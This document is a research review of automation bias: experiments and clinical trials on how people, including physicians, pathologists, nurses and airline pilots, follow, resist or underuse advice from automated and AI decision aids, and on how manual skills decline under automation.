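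The result weakens the objection that only novices follow false warnings. It can't be used to estimate how often airline pilots make commission errors, because it concerns only one kind of warning, and the mistaken response to that warning was also the safe one. Pilots who reported feeling more accountable for their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but assigning accountability had no significant effect.

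### False alarms, missed events and unreliable aids

An aid with a fixed error rate can make mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two kinds of aid in the full version of their work, published in 2007. In their experiment, 32 undergraduates tracked a target while an aid helped them monitor a system. The aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than the one prone to misses. As in their earlier paper, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

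In five visual search experiments, Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble catching an AI system's misses than its false alarms. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) covers these experiments. A false alarm marks a specific place to look, so one check can expose it. To find a miss, a person has to search everything the aid left unmarked. But every false alarm has to be checked, and it may also lead people to distrust the aid.

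In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton studied how people respond to alarms they know are often false. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

Matching is usually a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25% of them. The person acts on a quarter of the true alarms and ignores three-quarters of the false ones, so is right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If a true alarm means a fire, responding to every alarm would be better still, because it would catch every fire.

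This behaviour resembles alert fatigue, but the response rate follows the share of alarms that are true rather than the number of alarms. Removing false alarms should raise the response rate whether the share or the number matters. Removing true and false alarms in equal proportion leaves the share unchanged, so it should help only if the number of alarms is part of the problem.

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to help. Performance rose with reliability, but below about 70% reliability, people generally did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability mattered more when the workload was high, which suggests that busy people relied on the aid to protect their other tasks.

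That figure is lower than the 80% implied by Skitka's results, but the 80% assumes that people would keep following an aid as it failed more often. They would probably become more cautious, so each failure would do less harm.

The 70% figure is an average over particular tasks and does not set a safe minimum. The rare-event screening system in the earlier example was right on 90% of all cases, far above 70%, yet only 8% of its alerts were true. A hospital that judged the system by its overall reliability would overestimate how useful its alerts are to staff.

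### How much of the task the machine does

Automation can gather information, analyse it, recommend or choose an action, or carry the action out. In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) use "degree of automation" to mean how much of this work the automation does. An aid that highlights an abnormal gauge has a lower degree than one that also shows which button to press.

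In a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, routine performance improved and workload fell as the degree of automation rose. When the automation failed, however, people using more automation performed worse and were less aware of what was happening. The harm was greatest when a system went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

This finding supports Bainbridge's argument that people struggle to take over work they no longer do. The experiments were too short for much skill to fade, so the losses more likely came from poor awareness of the current situation. Long-term deskilling could add to these losses.

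Later work casts doubt on how far the trade-off extends beyond simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find the expected trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Trained crews may have ways to stay informed that a student working alone at a screen lacks. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence that the trade-off can occur than that it must occur in a control room.

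Changing the degree of automation changes both the system and the person's role. If an aid only displays information, the person still makes the decision, but if it recommends an action, the person becomes more like an approver. The results therefore cannot show whether the change in the system or the change in role caused the loss in performance when the automation failed.

### Advice from AI systems

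Giuseppe Romeo and Daniela Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias published between January 2015 and April 2025. The experiments had 19,774 participants in total, and healthcare was the most common subject, with 11 experiments. Researchers usually measured automation bias as agreement with wrong recommendations. Some counted how often people changed their answer to match the AI's, or calculated how much weight people gave its advice.

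Romeo and Conti argue that excess trust does not fully explain automation bias. Some of the best evidence comes from two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), with 80 and 160 participants, which varied whether people saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before or after forming their own view. Those who saw it first were significantly more likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong. The order should not have changed how much they trusted the system at the outset, so a better explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their final answer towards it.

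Time had a similar effect in an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023) with 40 participants. People who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion were more strongly anchored to it, while those who had longer to study the problem beforehand relied more on their own judgement. Participants resisted the suggestion more on a spatial reasoning task, even when rushed. Approvers who receive a recommendation with each new case and have a queue to clear get no time to study the case first and little time to decide afterwards, the two conditions under which people deferred more.

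First impressions of a system also affected how people used it. Nourani and colleagues (2022) gave 116 people an AI system and varied whether they saw its strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it could do. Counting only wrong acceptances would not have revealed that underestimation.

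In the review's largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people to identify aircraft. People who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most relied on it appropriately. A short course might therefore move beginners from too little reliance to too much. But people chose how much to learn about AI, so knowledge may not have caused the difference. The experiment also supplied 45% of the review's participants, so the total number of participants is a poor guide to how broad the evidence is.

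#### Explanations of the advice

Romeo and Conti found little evidence that explanations help people notice when an AI system is wrong, as designers often hope. Cecil and colleagues (2024) tested 1,403 people on a personnel selection task and found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice. They attributed this to the mental load of complex explanations. Vered and colleagues (2023), in two studies with 296 and 424 participants, concluded that explanations could increase unwarranted trust in the system. People seemed to treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to believe the answer.

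Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception when they gave 731 people mazes to solve with help from an AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. This fits the earlier calculation of minutes per caught error, since an explanation should help most when it makes checking quicker. A person can check a proposed route through a maze by following it, but has no similar way to check an explanation of why an applicant suits a job, even if it is clearly written.

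Romeo and Conti conclude that getting people to verify advice is more promising than just making it transparent. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), 93 people chose job candidates with help from an AI dashboard. Those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. A display that condensed the information into a single matching score led people to check less but did not make their decisions significantly worse. Researchers therefore need to measure the quality of decisions as well as the amount of checking, because less checking does not prove harm.

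#### Evidence that people follow their own views

Three papers in the review found no general tendency to follow automated advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, on decisions about whether to keep teachers in their jobs. When an algorithm gave a teacher a low score, participants were more inclined to end the contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name rather than a Dutch-sounding one. They followed the advice selectively, when it matched a stereotype. Selten and colleagues (2023) found that 124 police officers tended to accept recommendations that agreed with their own judgement, and Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found the same pattern in mental health decisions by 114 participants.

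Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, cannot explain why people sometimes rely on wrong advice that they say they distrust. They cite radiologists who rated AI advice as poor but followed it anyway. This shows that both patterns occur, but not which is more common. Whether people see the AI's answer before or after making up their minds probably matters, because those who see it first may have no existing view to defend.

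The selective pattern is evidence that operators do not simply accept all automated advice. But it gives little reason to trust approval as a safeguard, because an officer will approve a mistake they share with the system and may reject correct advice when their own judgment is wrong.

The review treats automation bias and complacency as one thing, so it cannot show whether they have different causes. It gives no pooled estimate of the size of the bias. The database search missed several relevant studies, which Romeo and Conti added from reference lists and their own files. They included only work that addressed automation bias or over-reliance, so they may have left out experiments in which people used AI advice well and nobody had reason to mention bias.

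### From the laboratory to the workplace

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment, which makes the groups similar. When the groups do the same task and only the aid's reliability or the timing of its advice differs, that difference probably explains any difference in their behaviour. The results support the first half of the claim under test, that conditions can change behaviour greatly while a person's role stays the same. Most of these experiments did not vary the role by itself, so they cannot support the second half.

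Laboratory experiments also cannot show how large the effects are at work. Skitka's students took part for course credit and harmed nobody when they missed an event. People with more to lose might check more carefully, but the pilots' response to the fire warning suggests that professional experience does not always make people check. Sato and colleagues (2020) varied the apparent risk in a simulation with 40 participants and an alerting system that was 70% reliable. The high-risk group trusted the system more, especially under heavy load. Romeo and Conti conclude from this experiment that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, but a small experiment with simulated danger is weak evidence for that.

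Failures are also far more frequent in the laboratory. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. In one experiment on ECG reading that Romeo and Conti reviewed, half of the automated diagnoses shown singly were wrong, compared with 9% of the Swedish readings of atrial fibrillation and flutter. Experimenters need many failures because a session with one failure gives each participant only one chance to catch it.

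The high failure rate in these experiments could bias the results in either direction. People who see a failure every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than an operator who sees one a year, so the experiments may understate how often operators miss a rare failure. But frequent failures also increase the number of errors caused by following bad recommendations. If people follow 65% of wrong instructions, they make 3.9 errors per hundred events when six of the instructions are wrong, but only about one error per thousand events when 1.6 per thousand are wrong.

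Short sessions also limit the evidence. Two hours in a simulator is long enough for people to start missing the automation's failures, but too short to show how a year of using it affects their skills, or how they respond to alerts after thousands of them. Volunteers in most experiments also have no colleagues to ask and no supervisor who complains when they fall behind.

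## Trials with professionals who receive AI advice

Researchers have tested physicians, nurses and pathologists on cases from their own fields, with advice from real or simulated AI systems, to see whether the laboratory findings hold for trained staff. Many of these professionals followed wrong advice that their training should have helped them reject. In other trials, experts gave too little weight to good advice, or rarely changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one because of the system's mistakes.

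### Errors planted in a chatbot's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included training in critically evaluating chatbot output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, while the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

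Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Under the registered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice, and sensible next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 points. Qazi and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for other influences on the scores and estimated a difference of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. For the final diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

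The 14-point loss probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. The registered plan was to compare the groups across all six cases, but the group given flawed advice received sound advice on three of them. If the errors affected only the other three, the average loss on those was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

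But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 79%, good advice raised scores and the flawed set lowered them by about 6 points each. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed set did no net harm, because its three sound recommendations offset the three bad ones.

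### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician who reads a mistaken laboratory report, or hears a confident colleague name the wrong disease, will also do worse. Testing this would require another group that received identical wrong recommendations attributed to a human expert. If both groups lost the same number of points, none of the loss would be due to the advice coming from a machine. A further group with no advice would show how much of the difference was harm caused by the wrong advice.

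In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with advice that was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

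Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both specialties, and labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, yet it affected their diagnoses just as much. Some physicians resisted wrong advice much better than others. About 28% of the radiologists were wrong on both cases with wrong advice, while another 28% were right on both. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong on both and 17% were right on both.

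This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it comes from an online test with eight cases. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised a machine expert more than a human expert with the same error rate. Such a difference might appear only after people have seen the adviser fail several times.

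The objection weakens the claim that physicians defer to machines because they are machines. It matters less to the question of whether physician approval works as a safeguard, since a physician who approves a wrong diagnosis has failed to catch the error, whoever wrote it. Physicians can also show automation bias without trusting software more than colleagues, as long as the case contains evidence that a competent physician could have used to reject the advice. A group working without advice would show whether that evidence was enough.

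Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these rates of correct ratings:

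| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the system's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked accuracy only in those cases would see little difference between its more and less experienced radiologists. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right, but they still made mistakes on more than half of the mammograms.

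### Feedback that contradicts the system

Physicians often find out later whether a patient recovered, which gives them a chance to discover that a system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians to test whether they would use that chance. Participants saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

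The labels had no bearing on whether the treatment worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both the "highly sensitive" and "less sensitive" groups. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. Had they treated the others as often, about five more of those 30 patients would have recovered.

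Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, since the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. They gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The label had affected the evidence they collected. On average, they left about 13 of the other patients untreated but only about three of the "highly sensitive" ones, too few to show how such patients did without the drug.

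In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. A lack of evidence explains these errors less well here, because physicians left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated on average and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

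Only the difference between the labels can count as automation bias, because people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, even with no AI involved. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet volunteers, in which the instructions did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI. This fits the objection that people follow wrong information from any source. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of the system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

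The task was also much simpler than medical practice. Physicians had no patient histories to compare with the labels, and nobody told them whether the system was experimental or validated. Vinas and colleagues point out that most physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reasons not to. That habit is sensible when the classification has been properly tested.

### An AI system that gradually fails

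Physicians seldom get feedback as quickly as that, so they may have to notice a failing system from its output alone. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues studied this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), with 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians in Germany. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three.

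Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they classified each recording. The other half classified each recording first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. Researchers call the second arrangement *cognitive forcing* because it makes people form their own view.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Participants would have scored 90% in the first block by accepting every recommendation. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and participants rejected more than half of them. However, half of the recordings were normal and half abnormal, so guessing at random would have scored about 50%.

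Cognitive forcing, in which participants made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who judged first did not get significantly worse during the session, so they were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did.

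The participants may have had good reason to defer to the AI at first. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of recordings alone, the AI is right about 96%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right eight times as often as the physician. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, the physician is right twice as often as the AI. A physician who doesn't notice the decline and keeps deferring will then do worse than they would alone.

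Participants could have noticed the decline from how often they disagreed with the AI. The same physician would disagree with it on 30% of recordings in the first block and 75% in the last. When the experiment ended, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing a decline, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. The researchers suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

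In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction, so it is hard to say how much of the final drop came from the AI's errors. The confusing pictures alone probably don't explain it, because initial answers made with the same pictures did not show a similar drop. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could also have contributed.

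The result for cognitive forcing conflicts with other evidence on the order of advice. Agudo and colleagues found that people judging guilt agreed with a wrong AI more often when they saw its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians also deferred more to a language model when they saw its explanation first. One possible reason is that giving an initial answer makes each disagreement with the AI explicit. People might then defend their answer, or doubt it if they believe the system is 96% accurate. The reversal in the last block came from groups of only 24 participants, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it. Researchers are also testing other remedies, including a behavioural nudge in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral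 Nudges*.

### Partial influence on pathologists and nurses

People can also move part of the way towards an AI's answer without adopting it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in the pathology trial mentioned earlier, in which deferring to the AI corrected 29 of the experts' assessments and spoiled 38. The experts estimated tumour-cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

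Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the experts' own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44. With those weights, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up at about 29%. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. This expert's estimate would have crossed that threshold even though the expert didn't fully accept the AI's figure.

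This anchoring is not necessarily an error, because it is reasonable to give an equally good, independent adviser about half the weight. The experts gave poor AI estimates less weight than good ones, but still took them into account.

For half of the images in each round, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assisted estimates each. But their average error in those cases rose from 19 percentage points without the countdown to 28 with it. The weight they gave the AI also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

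Rosbach and colleagues calculated a 7% rate of automation bias by dividing the 38 losses by all 560 assisted estimates. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong, since only then could an expert abandon a correct answer for a wrong AI estimate. But no group made both sets of estimates without AI, so some of the 38 may be ordinary inconsistency in judging percentages by eye. The researchers concluded that automation bias was not the main bias at work, because the pathologists often seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment.

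Wrong predictions seemed to have a much larger effect among nurses in a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The researchers also describe the experiment in an essay, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*. They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Participants saw the cases with no AI help, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

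Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and the notes alone had a similar but smaller effect. The AI did poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so each could in principle have made up for the other's errors, but the misleading predictions led participants to treat emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies.

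These percentages describe ratings on the best and worst predictions, so they do not show how many patients a typical system would harm. Unlike the study by Qazi and colleagues, this one included a group without AI, so it shows that misleading predictions made participants perform worse than they did alone. However, 97% of the participants were students, and a dozen nurses are too few to estimate reliably how licensed staff would respond.

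### Experts who underuse good advice

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also ignored the fact that the AI's predictions and their own judgments were not independent, since both were based on the same X-ray.

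A radiologist can err by underusing an AI's advice or by counting the evidence they share twice. Suppose that 10% of similar patients have a condition, and that the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 40% while the AI puts it at 80%. If the two used entirely separate evidence, the correct combined probability would be 96%. If the AI had already taken account of everything the radiologist saw, the correct probability would be 80%. A radiologist who settles on 55% has underused the AI in either case. One who goes to 96% when the evidence overlaps has counted the shared part twice.

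Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help if they give its advice too little weight, but it could do more harm when they treat that advice as independent of the evidence they already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that when people treat overlapping evidence as independent, AI help can make their decisions worse than no help. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses under some conditions.

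In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians also gained little from access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, about eight times the gain physicians got from using it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Some physicians may also have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answer.

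Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

The strongest evidence that experts can use good advice and resist bad advice comes from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI system. Pathologists diagnosed cases with and without its help, producing 5,264 assisted readings. In 477 of these, the pathologist was right with the AI but wrong without it, and in 32 the reverse was true. By these counts, the AI raised the share of correct diagnoses from about 83%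 to 91%.

PulmoFoundation's prediction was wrong in 120 of the readings, and only 12 of those, or one in ten, met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The rate would be higher if it counted only readings where the pathologist had been right unaided, since a pathologist who was already wrong had no correct diagnosis to lose. The other 20 losses of a correct diagnosis did not meet the definition. Some of them probably occurred because pathologists read the same case differently on two occasions, as happens in any trial that compares two readings by the same person.

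### Knowledge of AI in security decisions

Most evidence on security decisions comes from members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, for the aircraft identification experiment described earlier. The decision aid was either a human or an AI, and the researchers varied how much testing and training they said it had received. People's answers varied with the aid's described competence, the difficulty of the task and their overall trust in AI. People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with the least knowledge tended to reject it.

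Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for military staff in this task, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and nobody yet has decades of experience with AI in the role. This is plausible for a first glance at a silhouette, but less convincing for an operator who has drilled on the system, knows how it tends to fail, and will answer to a commander for a mistake.

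The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice even though they had taken a short course on AI. That trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course made them more or less vulnerable to flawed advice, or had no effect.

### Why the trials disagree

These trials differ most in how often the advice was wrong:

| Trial | Participants | Wrong advice | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
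| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Scores 14 points lower than with unaltered advice |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians | 2 of 8 cases | 28% of radiologists and 42% of others wrong on both |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 cases | 20% to 46% correct on those cases, depending on experience |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and students | 10% of cases, rising to 100% | Accuracy fell from 81% to 58% |
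| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half of the images | 29 assessments corrected, 38 spoiled |
| PulmoFoundation trial | Pathologists | 120 of 5,264 readings | 477 diagnoses corrected, 32 made less accurate |

A low error rate explains much of PulmoFoundation's good overall result, because the pathologists had few chances to follow a mistake. It does not explain why only one in ten of the wrong predictions harmed their performance. One possible reason is that PulmoFoundation's mistakes were genuine, whereas Qazi and colleagues inserted errors deliberately. A planted error can appear in an easy case where a real system would seldom fail, and researchers may make it more persuasive than a real one. But the errors in the tumour-cell trial were also genuine and still misled experts, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

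Differences in the experts' own ability probably explain more. Pathologists diagnosed 83% of the lung cases correctly without help, so they usually had a sound opinion to compare with the AI's. Estimates of tumour-cell percentages by eye are notoriously inconsistent, which makes a precise number from the AI harder to dismiss. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists were also the best at resisting wrong suggestions. But experience did not affect the results of the heart-sound trial, and Gaube and colleagues found no personal characteristic that predicted who would follow bad advice.

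Time pressure is a weaker explanation. Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, and participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked, but wrong advice still reduced accuracy in both trials. Only Rosbach and colleagues varied the time limit, and this changed the size of the errors but not their frequency.

None of the trials varied the consequences of a mistake. Participants worked mostly on fictitious cases, stored images or old records, where an error harmed nobody. Low stakes may have made participants careless, but that does not easily explain why trials with similarly low stakes reached different results.

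Over-reliance and under-reliance may also have a common cause. If experts give an AI's answer roughly half the weight regardless of its quality, they will lose accuracy with a poor system and miss much of the benefit of an excellent one. The heart-sound trial fits this account, because the same participants underused the AI when it was 90% accurate and followed it too often once it failed. The tumour-cell experts fit it only partly, because they gave the AI's poorer estimates less weight.

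## Measurements of skill with the automation switched off

The professionals in those trials could usually see the AI's advice when they gave their final answer, so the results give little idea of how they would cope if the system failed and stayed off. Researchers have measured unassisted performance in airline pilots, in doctors who search the bowel for growths, and in students and volunteers in short experiments.

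### Airline pilots flying by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA flight simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which holds the planned route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

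The researchers distinguished hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skills, such as working out where the aircraft is, what has to happen next, and whether an instrument has failed. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their cognitive skill.

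The 747 pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well. All 16 had practised flying by raw instrument readings in their early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 8% of assignments with full automation and on 15% when flying entirely by hand. Altitude errors of more than 300 feet rose from 2% to 10%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The pilots had most trouble when they steered by hand but left the engines to an automatic throttle. While climbing away from an abandoned landing, they missed 38% of speed assignments this way and 6% when flying entirely by hand.

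The 16 pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the old equipment worked. The serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, check the aircraft's position and decide what to do next.

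The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
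| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many did not compare the faulty instrument with a working one nearby. In the airspeed failure, no instrument gave a correct reading, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before resolving the problem. Pilots who said their airline's regular training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

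About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was on and 5% when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots lose their cognitive skills unless they follow what the automation is doing instead of thinking about other things.

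That is plausible, but a pilot whose mind wanders in a simulator may make mistakes that day through inattention without having lost any skill. The sample was also only 16 pilots, so a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody had given these pilots the same test earlier in their careers, so we cannot tell from the results how much skill they had lost. The copilot also had instructions not to point out problems, whereas a real copilot would mention them.

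Other researchers have found a greater decline in hand-eye skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using raw instrument readings. Long-haul pilots kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of accuracy than total flying experience or time since flight school.

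The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as a needle at the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann averaged all deviations, including small ones. A pilot can therefore have lost some precision by the second measure and still be acceptable by the first. It is less clear how much of the loss comes from automation, because long-haul crews make only a few flights a month and would get less practice at landing than short-haul crews even without an autopilot.

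*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) had already reached a similar result by measuring hand-flying experience directly. Ebbatson recorded pilots' control movements as well as the aircraft's path, because the path alone doesn't fully show how well someone is flying. An examiner rated a significant proportion of the pilots as poor on a demanding manual task. Recent hand-flying predicted their performance, especially how well they held airspeed, but longer-term manual experience did not.

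Pilots seem to know that their skills have declined, but not by how much. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 pilots at US airlines about their instrument flying, then had an examiner grade them on five manoeuvres flown from raw instrument readings without a briefing. A grade of 4 out of 5 met the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate. The average grade was below 4 for every manoeuvre, ranging from under 2.4 for holding in a fixed pattern, which pilots rarely do on raw readings, to 3.2 for take-off. Before the test, 79% had agreed that their skills had declined, but none had disagreed with a statement that they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw readings.

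The certificate gives Gillen's comparison a rough baseline, because everyone who holds it must have met the standard once. But candidates prepare for that test, and these pilots had no chance to. Gillen also found no difference between pilots of large aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of smaller ones, who make many. Haslbeck and Hoermann's result suggests there should be one, but Gillen had only 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, too few to detect a moderate difference.

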